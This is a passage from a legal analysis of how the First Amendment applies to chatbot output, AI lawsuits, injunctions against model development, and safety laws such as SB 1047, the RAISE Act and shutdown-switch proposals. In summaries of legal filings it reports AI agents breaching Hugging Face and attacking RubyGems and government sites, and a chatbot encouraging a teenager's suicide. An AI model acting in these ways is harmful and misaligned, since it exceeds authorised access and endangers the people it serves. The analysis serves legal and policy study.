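The defendants wanted an immediate appeal, which federal procedure allows only with permission, and several free-speech groups filed briefs in support. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as a pervasive tool for communication and creating knowledge. No appeals court ruled on the question before the case ended. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies settled several similar suits "in principle" at the same time, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

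### The argument that no human is speaking

The argument against coverage is that speech comes from a person who means to express something, but a chatbot is not a person, and no person chose the words it produces. On this view, its output is the product of a tool, like the reading on a gauge.

Conway noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with rights under the Constitution, and the company had relied on its users' rights instead. The disagreement is about whether anyone else counts as the speaker, and whether there has to be a speaker at all.

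In some chatbot outputs, but not all, no person chose the words. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups, gave the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a polite email telling a neighbour to turn down the music. The email mostly expresses what the user wants to say. They also cited reports that programmers at X had instructed its chatbot to emphasize claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which it did even when users asked about other subjects. In that case, people at the company chose the message.

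It is harder to find a human author for a Character's declaration of love to a lonely boy. The two groups suggest that users direct chatbots implicitly as well as explicitly. For example, a journalist who steered Microsoft's chatbot into role-play was astonished when it professed secret desires, because he had not noticed that his prompts had asked for them. By the same reasoning, Sewell would have been expressing himself through messages that he apparently thought came from someone else, which stretches the idea of expression very far.

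Earlier cases do not settle whether speech requires a human who intends a message. Garcia's lawyers argued that it does, borrowing the requirement from the test for wordless conduct, such as burning a draft card. The company objected that nobody applies this test to words. Conway agreed that the test was designed for conduct, but she inferred that words must be expressive too. She also quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". Scalia was defending the rights of corporations, which people run, so he had no reason to consider speech without a human author.

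Suppose a state bans all public chatbots from criticizing the state government. If output is merely a tool's product, the ban needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the state could cite preventing misinformation about public services. Hardly anyone would accept that result, so the example is a good test of the claim that the First Amendment never covers output.

Someone who makes that claim can still object to the ban on other grounds. A user who wants help writing a leaflet against the governor has a free-speech interest in the leaflet. A developer can object to having to adopt the state's political line. The government's aim is itself suspect. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a state may punish libel but may not punish only the libel that criticizes the government. Since that rule forbids viewpoint discrimination even within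 a category of unprotected speech, a court could plausibly extend it to a machine's output.

So the ban can be unconstitutional even if much of what models produce isn't speech. The objection based on the government's aim is the narrowest of these, because it would not affect a rule against explaining how to culture anthrax. The objection based on the user's leaflet is broader. A security researcher who asks for sample attack code to include in an article also has an interest in what she writes, so accepting this objection would make at least some safety filters a free-speech matter too.

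### Listeners' rights and developers' choices

One argument for First Amendment coverage of model output relies on the rights of the audience, so it depends less than the others on finding an author. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the Post Office held "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressee, so it did not have to decide whether the foreign sender had any.

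*Lamont* helps chatbot users because it shows that a restriction can violate the First Amendment even when the source of the words has no rights. But the mail in that case had human authors. If listeners' rights didn't depend on there being an author, they would need some other limit, since people also get information from thermometers and rocks. A geologist, for example, has no First Amendment right to dig up a protected site just because she would learn something from it.

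Language is a reasonable place to draw that limit. People read a chatbot's essay about tariffs for the same reasons they read a columnist's, and a state that wanted to control what citizens believe about tariffs would gain as much from censoring either. This reasoning doesn't apply to outputs that no one reads. When an AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it act) sends a command that deletes a database, the recipient is a computer. Under *Corley*, the DVD-software case, code can be speech because it can inform people as well as instruct computers, but this command doesn't inform anyone.

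Attack code that a chatbot writes for a human user falls between these examples. The user may study the code or run it, but a listener's right would protect only studying it. A court that accepted the right would still have to consider why the state objects to the code.

Developers also have their own argument, based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation apply this reasoning to training choices, which a developer might also cite in defence of its weights. They point out that developers write specifications of what a model should and should not say, and pay people to rate draft answers against company guidelines. A company could, for instance, tell its raters to prefer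 answers critical of abortion.

They compare this with ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA asked about other family members when a user mentioned "my mother", and about the father himself when a user mentioned "my father". Weizenbaum expressed something through these rules, although he could not predict every conversation. A modern developer controls the wording much less closely, but the groups argue that the law has never required perfect control. The Supreme Court recognized cable companies' choice of channels as speech even though the companies did not write the programmes.

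*Moody* gives this argument less support than it seems to. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour without applying the company's own standards, and a chatbot tuned to keep people talking may resemble such a feed. Barrett expressed doubt about choices left to an AI model, using the example of a tool told simply to remove "hateful" posts, and Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that case. The comparison is imperfect because Barrett was writing about removing people's posts, while Character.AI's model writes its own text.

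The argument from training choices is also harder to apply to harmful outputs, because the developer has often tried to prevent them. The two groups quote OpenAI's specification, in which the company told its models not to give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people. If a model gives such steps anyway, OpenAI can hardly call them its message. It can reply that publishers keep their protection when they fail to catch a problem. The newspaper in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) won even though it had printed an advertisement without checking it against its own files, but that advertisement had human authors who meant what it said.

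The groups' position may also be too broad. They count even unconscious bias in the labelling of training pictures as an expressive choice. If a developer's unnoticed mistakes are expression, almost every engineering decision about a chatbot would be expression too.

A ban on models criticizing the government would override a deliberate choice by any developer that wants its model to discuss politics candidly, so that developer would have a strong free-speech claim. A requirement that a model not encourage a child to kill himself overrides no choice that any known developer has made. Developers therefore seem to express themselves through some features of their models, but not through everything a model writes.

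### Why damages are less exposed than rules in advance

If a higher court holds that chatbot output is speech, damages suits will remain possible but will face limits that courts have long applied to suits against authors, publishers and broadcasters.

The First Amendment applies to private lawsuits. An Alabama official won $500,000 in damages from the *New York Times* over an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters that the paper had not checked. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state court's enforcement of a damages claim is government action and that fear of such awards can make publishers censor themselves. A chatbot maker that fears a large verdict may likewise train its model to refuse all conversations about suicide, including ones that would help someone.

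Even so, liability after harm is less exposed to a free-speech challenge than a rule set in advance. It forbids no particular output, and a plaintiff must prove injury, causation and usually fault, requirements that the Supreme Court in *Chiles* thought could leave speech breathing room. Negligence law also applies to bus drivers and surgeons as much as to software companies. A developer cannot realistically ask a judge to suspend it, as it could with a new statute on chatbot answers. Courts instead consider the free-speech defence in particular cases, with evidence about what the chatbot wrote and what followed.

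The company can also choose how to reduce the danger, which a statute requiring a specified refusal would not allow. The company can verify ages, warn parents, alert a human reviewer, retrain the model, or pay for the harm when it occurs.

These advantages are weaker when the claim is about the chatbot's words themselves. Character Technologies argued in its motion to dismiss, as quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, that courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. Garcia also asked for an order changing how the chatbot worked, which would have looked much more like regulation than a damages award.

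### Mushrooms, incitement and a manual for murder

Three older cases show the likely limits of liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose what to eat, became severely ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. Product liability did not apply because the plaintiffs were complaining about the book's ideas, and negligence failed because a publisher has no general duty to check an author's facts. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage publishing.

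The court suggested that software might be treated differently from a book if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom arguably fits that description. Its developer also differs from Putnam, which neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia. If the developer calls itself a publisher, the injured person has no separate author to sue, and if it calls itself the author, it loses the protection of the rule that publishers don't have to check other people's work.

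*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible revenge against the government. The Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. No developer intends its chatbot to provoke such action, so a plaintiff who has to satisfy *Brandenburg* will almost always lose.

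The standard covers advocacy, but some speech helps with a crime without advocating anything. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers whose instructions the murderer had followed in some detail. The Fourth Circuit let the case go to trial, reasoning that step-by-step instructions for murder are not the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. The publisher settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

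*Rice* is the best precedent for holding someone liable for dangerous instructions, but it depended on an extraordinary concession. To get a quick ruling on the law, the publisher agreed, for its motion only, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. The court warned that the First Amendment might bar liability if a publisher merely foresaw misuse. Without that limit, a chemistry textbook's author could be liable when a reader made a bomb.

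The state of mind that a plaintiff must prove therefore matters a great deal, and it varies with the kind of speech:

- For false statements about a public official, *Sullivan* requires that the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- For false statements about a private person, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) allows liability for negligence but not liability without fault.
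- For threats, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) requires at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat.
- For incitement, *Brandenburg* requires intent.

The courts in these cases did not say which standard applies when a chatbot gives harmful advice to a private person. A model has no state of mind that the law recognizes, so the plaintiff has to show what the company knew or should have known. A plaintiff could win under a negligence standard by showing that a careful company would have tested its chatbot with distressed teenagers, but would need evidence such as an internal report that managers read and ignored under a recklessness standard.

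Strict liability for a chatbot's words seems the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because *Gertz* forbids liability without fault even for a false and damaging statement. This gives plaintiffs another reason to base their complaints on age checks and alerts rather than the chatbot's words.

### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, a suit against OpenAI alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. The plaintiff argues that OpenAI should have built its chatbot to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. Florida's attorney general opened a separate criminal investigation.

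OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A woman whose husband died in the attack answered that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has since asked the court to dismiss three suits. It denies both that chatbots are liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The motions appeared to be still pending at the start of December 2026.

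OpenAI's defence is strong on the facts about the student union. A campus newspaper could print the same information, nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted to help a murderer, and *Rice* gives little support to a claim based on foreseeable misuse alone. OpenAI can also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used services open to everyone.

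The defence is weaker against the claim about alerts. A chatbot company holds the whole conversation, whereas a newspaper does not know who reads its article about lunch hours or what else that reader has been asking. If the messages together revealed a plan, a duty to tell someone would not have required ChatGPT to withhold any facts. Such a duty regulates conduct, although a court may still decline to create it. Companies would have to monitor private conversations for signs of danger, and many innocent users would come under suspicion.

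A court could easily reach different results on the two claims in the same case. A judge could hold that the First Amendment bars liability for answering the question and still let a jury decide whether OpenAI carelessly ignored warning signs.

### Court orders to stop development

Two lawsuits from 2026 ask judges to stop companies from building new models. Such an order is harder to defend than damages, mainly because it takes effect before anyone has proved that the next model would hurt a particular person.

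In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and the common law. The state also wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains. OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

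On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. According to *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT, or collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. OpenAI would also have to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, keep it from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention, and limit its human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

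The free-speech problems differ from one term to the next. States may punish misleading advertising, so the term about misrepresentation is the easiest to defend. The data term resembles ordinary privacy law. Keeping minors off ChatGPT altogether is much harder to justify, since the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

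The term about the first person directly controls wording. Florida can argue that "I" misleads people into thinking they are talking to a person, and Conway let Garcia's deception claim proceed over Characters that insisted they were human. But a rule against claiming to be human would address that problem. A rule against the first person would also restrict a chatbot's stories and apply to conversations with adults who know they are using a machine.

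The request to stop development is harder to classify. Training a model involves running computers and sends no message to anyone outside the company. Most of the evidence in the motion also concerns conduct. Florida cites a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an attack on a software service called RubyGems, and attempted hacks of US government websites. A state that wants to prevent break-ins can rely on *Arcara*, the bookshop case, because breaking into a computer expresses nothing.

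OpenAI could answer that the order would reach much further than the break-ins. During training, a developer makes the editorial choices that the digital-rights groups describe, and stopping training would prevent a new model from writing essays as well as from hacking. If a court accepted that this burdens speech, it could apply *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which requires even a content-neutral injunction to burden no more speech than necessary. An order requiring OpenAI to contain its agents during training and testing would fit the evidence better than an order against new models. If "independent" guardrails mean that an outside body must approve each model, the company would also call the order a prior restraint.

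An injunction is also riskier for the defendant than a damages suit. A company can usually appeal a damages verdict before it pays, but it generally has to obey an injunction until a higher court lifts it, and may be punished for contempt even if the order turns out to violate the First Amendment.

The argument for an injunction is that damages are useless against the largest risks. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, no company could pay for the losses, and many of the people entitled to sue would be dead. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report Uthmeier's position that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. A court may agree that money is an inadequate remedy and still want proof that the danger is likely and that the order would reduce it. No ruling on the request was known as of early December 2026.

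On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs, lists bioweapons and cyberattacks as the main dangers.

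The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful business practices but does not let them seek damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better ones) and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. To win on that basis, they must identify other laws that these practices break. They must also show that they themselves lost money or property, a requirement California voters added in 2004. The case could therefore fail without any ruling on free speech.

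If the case gets past those obstacles, the companies' First Amendment defence would be weakest against a ban on recursive self-improvement. A model that rewrites training software inside a data centre may have no human audience, and *Corley* treats code as speech only so far as it conveys something to people. The defence would be stronger against a ban on deployment, because millions of users could argue that the order stops them from getting answers from a new model and writing with it.

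The plaintiffs in both lawsuits use the companies' own warnings against them. The nonprofits quote executives on catastrophic risk, and Florida's lawyers write that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The First Amendment does not prevent this, since the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that a person's words can be evidence of what they knew or intended. The warnings could help prove recklessness in a damages suit. But an executive who calls for a law to slow the whole industry has not agreed to an order against one company. If courts treated such statements as consent, executives would have good reason to stop making them.

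The day after the nonprofits filed, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled. There was no sign of a decision by the start of December.

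## California's vetoed SB 1047 and duties of security and safe deployment

Florida and the nonprofit groups are asking judges to impose safety rules that no legislature has enacted. California came close in 2024 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which would have set rules for how developers of the largest models guard, test and release them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill*, 2024). In his veto message, quoted in R Street's *California's AI Contradiction*, he objected to "stringent standards" for even the most basic functions of AI systems. No court considered the bill, but it remains the fullest American example of safety duties that regulate conduct.

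The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Its duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

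Much of the published commentary is about an earlier version of the bill, which was more open to a free-speech challenge. That version required a developer to declare before training, under penalty of perjury, whether its model could have hazardous capabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The declaration would have gone to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. The final text dropped the perjury penalty and the agency. It required developers to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and to send the attorney general a compliance statement within 30 days after a model first went into use. No official had to approve a model before its release.

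### Guarding the weights

SB 1047 would have required developers to set up reasonable cybersecurity against "unauthorized access", including by well-resourced attackers, before training began. This duty would not suppress any publication by a company that keeps its weights secret. A comparison with the ink tax would be weak because the bill used computing power and cost to determine which models it covered. A court following *Arcara* would probably not apply the *O'Brien* test. If it did, the duty should pass, because the state's interest in preventing theft is the same whatever the model writes, and the bill required only protections appropriate to the risk.

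The same clause required protection against "misuse" and "unsafe post-training modifications". This was a problem for open-weight developers, who cannot stop others from retraining downloaded models. Amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports. Because the bill treated every copy as a separate "derivative", copies on other people's machines fell outside the clause. It is not entirely clear whether the limit also applied to the original model, but a court worried about the First Amendment could have concluded that it did.

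### Shutdown switches

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* points out that the original wording was incompatible with open models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The final definition covered only training and the copies the developer controlled. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee assured open-source programmers that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

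Requiring a developer to be able to shut down a model barely burdens speech, because the capability restricts nothing until someone uses it. The bill mostly left that decision to the developer, which had to describe in advance when it would shut a model down. The requirement would easily satisfy O'Brien, since the reason for stopping a model that is attacking a power station has nothing to do with any message.

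An order to use the shutdown switch would be harder to defend. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, and shutting down a popular model would stop the attack but also interrupt millions of people's writing. The state would cite *Arcara*. The developer would cite *Madsen* and argue that the court could stop the attacking agents and leave the rest of the service running.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is more detailed. It would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that the company or a cabinet secretary identifies as risky. The risks include violations of the company's own terms of service. Suspending an account that is running an attack is easy to justify. But a use pattern can also consist of the questions people ask, and if an official had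 users suspended for those questions, the suspensions would depend on content.

### Checks on customers who rent computing power

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters, which it defined as linked machines theoretically capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, its means of payment and its purpose, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years in case the attorney general requested them.

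SB 1047's customer checks resemble those banks make on people who open accounts. Renting out computers expresses nothing, so only the customer has a plausible free-speech complaint, which is that it must give up its anonymity before it can create a model. The Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but the Ohio law required authors to put their names on the leaflets themselves, whereas SB 1047 would have put the customer's name in a supplier's files. California's interest in knowing who is training the most powerful models also doesn't depend on what those models will write, so the duty to identify customers would probably pass the O'Brien test.

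Cluster operators might have had a better argument under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, with no chance for a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first.

### Reasonable care before release

The SB 1047 duty most exposed to a free-speech challenge would have applied just before a model went into use. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, record its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have made the model available to the public and could have used it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

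A company that offers its model over the internet can comply in many ways, such as filtering answers, closing suspicious accounts, or repairing a safeguard the day after someone breaks it. It gives up all of these options if it publishes the model's weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) traced the bill's problems to its failure to distinguish between deploying a system and releasing the weights and code. MacCarthy (2026) acknowledges in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can in some cases strip the safeguards from an open model in minutes. The bill would have required developers to plan for such tampering.

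If a model without its safeguards would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer might have no reasonable precaution left except to withhold the weights. The safety duty would then ban publication of that model in effect, even without an explicit rule against publishing. Developers of less dangerous models might also have held back, since a violation that caused harm could bring a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. Representative Zoe Lofgren, quoted in Reason, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models.

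If the First Amendment covers weights, which is disputed, the outcome under the O'Brien test would be uncertain. A state plainly has the power to prevent mass deaths and a strong interest in doing so, although under *Junger* it would have to show that the danger is real. The third condition, that the state's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression, is harder to meet. California could argue that it objected to what the weights do in a computer, and that the bill restricted even internal use, where there is no public audience. The challenger would point to the definition of critical harm, which included cyberattacks that rely on a model's "precise instructions", since instructions do harm by informing a reader.

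After *Chiles*, a court might apply strict scrutiny to the part of the bill about instructions even if it treated attacks by the model itself as conduct. California could still win, as the federal government did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The exclusion for publicly accessible information would help, because it limited the bill to assistance people could not easily find elsewhere.

The fourth condition depends on whether anything short of withholding the weights would work. Prosecuting the attacker restricts less speech but is little use once an epidemic has started. A developer might instead remove hazardous material from the training data so that the published model never learns it. The bill allowed this because the bill limited the risk and left the method to the developer.

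Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill an unconstitutional prior restraint on code. This criticism addressed the earlier version, under which a hostile agency might have turned the certificates into a kind of licence. Under the final text, a developer could publish without permission and face penalties later. A court could still block a particular release by injunction, which would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

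### The burn-ban comparison and the critics' reply

After the state senate had passed the earlier version of the bill, Lawfare published an essay defending it against First Amendment objections. The writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that these objections were weak. One objection was that limiting the release of weights censors code, and another that requiring safeguards censors outputs. They answered both mainly by denying that any human is speaking. For example, they wrote that ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it.

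They conceded that the bill restricted some open releases, but only when a developer could not certify that its model was reasonably safe. They imagined a state rule under which experts would try to get a model to design a new bioweapon. If the model did so and no safeguard could prevent it, the developer would have to shelve the model until safety research improved. They compared this to a burn ban in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They would not have defended a state that rejected every certificate unread or deliberately set standards nobody could meet.

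The outdoor-fire example in *Chiles* has since given them some support, but the comparison works better for some dangers than for others. A burning effigy can set a hillside alight whoever it depicts, and a model that breaks into a power station on its own is dangerous in much the same way. But when a model explains to someone how to grow a pathogen, the danger comes from what that person learns. Burn bans also end when it rains, while a ban on releasing certain weights would last until someone invents safeguards that people who download the weights cannot remove, which may never happen.

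Critics reject the premise that nobody is speaking. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) extends the argument about developers' choices to guardrails. On this view, a duty to add safeguards replaces the developer's editorial judgment with the state's, even if the weights stay secret. The objection is weak when the safeguards block help with nerve gas, but it would be much stronger if regulators used "reasonable care" to demand filters on political answers.

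AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* goes further, referring to First Amendment problems with "all AI regulation". That is hard to reconcile with *Arcara*, at least for a duty to secure model weights.

The law professor Peter Salib believes that AI outputs are not protected speech, but he concedes that effective safety rules must limit what AIs are allowed to "say". If he is right, a state cannot defend a release duty as wholly content-neutral. It must persuade a court that outputs are not speech or meet a more demanding test.

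MacCarthy wants safety reviews to cover open-weight models and wants the government to ban models that fail. He would enforce the ban against websites that host the weights and cloud companies that run the models. He points out that governments already outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography despite imperfect enforcement. Both prohibitions restrict what people may distribute, so his examples suggest that a ban on publishing dangerous weights might be justified as a limit on speech, but they do not show that it would regulate only conduct.

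### New York's release clause

New York's legislature passed its own release ban in June 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Large developers could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An open-weight developer would have had the same difficulty as under SB 1047. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

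The release ban was still in the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 (Orrick, 2026). But Hochul had made her signature conditional on changes, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 deleted the ban, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on disclosure and reporting. No court had ruled on the release ban before political bargaining removed it.

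LawAI had defended the safeguard duties in both states' bills against several critics of AI regulation, including Rozenshtein. He doubts that model weights are usually speech, so his constitutional views would not have ruled out a release ban, though a legislature could still have good reasons not to pass one.

### Duties in force in 2026

No American statute in force in 2026 appears to set a minimum standard for protecting model weights or forbid releasing a model because it is too dangerous. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

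California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to imposing such duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, implement it and comply with it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company that promises to keep its weights on isolated machines and then leaves them on an ordinary server has broken the law through its conduct. But the company wrote that promise itself and could have promised less. New York's framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and that qualifier avoids a dispute with developers that publish their weights.

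New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it resembles an ordinary business registration. If releasing a model were speech, even this requirement could be challenged. In *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a permit requirement for door-to-door advocates even though the village issued the permits routinely and free of charge.

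Older, general laws may also require developers to take precautions. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to implement proper safeguards and monitoring, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). If he wins, a court could recognize duties like SB 1047's without an AI statute.

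That same week, Newsom proposed rules that in some respects go beyond the bill he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

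A lawyer quoted in Newsweek compared a mandatory shutdown switch to a fire extinguisher, but an emergency shutdown order is more like closing the building. A statute authorizing such an order would be easier to defend if it defined an emergency, limited how long the order could last and gave the developer prompt access to a judge. The lack of such limits counted against the encryption rules in *Bernstein*.

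## xAI's challenge to California's training-data disclosure law

Under the First Amendment, a duty to publish information can be harder to defend than a much more expensive duty to guard model weights, because it dictates what a company must say. This is true even though transparency laws look like the mildest way to regulate AI, since they don't ban models or releases and most companies can comply by posting a few web pages. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought an early test case for AI when it sued over California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models.

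### The three tests for compelled disclosure

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of such a case depends largely on which of three tests the court picks. The default for compelled speech is strict scrutiny. Courts apply less demanding tests to commercial speech, defined most narrowly as speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement.

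*Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) sets an intermediate test, under which the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances it, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. To save energy, New York had banned promotional advertising by electric utilities. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, partly because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances.

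The test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is much more lenient, and most disclosure laws survive it. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts from customers. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial interest and does not burden the business unduly.

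Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Many apply it to factual disclosures of all kinds, from cigarette warnings to labels showing where meat comes from. A minority would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements.

They also disagree about what is "uncontroversial". In the 2018 case about crisis pregnancy clinics, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice about abortion. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Courts have blocked warnings about cancer risks from the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists dispute the risks. Any law requiring AI companies to print warnings about their models would be vulnerable to the same objection, since experts dispute most claims about how dangerous advanced models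 are.

### Why two earlier California laws failed

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on how they moderate posts. Each company had to say whether and how its policies defined categories the state had chosen, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The trial court accepted the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports because they covered "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

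The judges suggested that California could still require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The law therefore failed because of the state's list of categories. Answering would have forced a company that had never written a policy on "radicalization" to reveal whether it thought the category worth defining.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a technology trade group challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required online businesses that children are likely to use to report on the risks their services posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The Ninth Circuit blocked this requirement under strict scrutiny too. In its view, the reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content.

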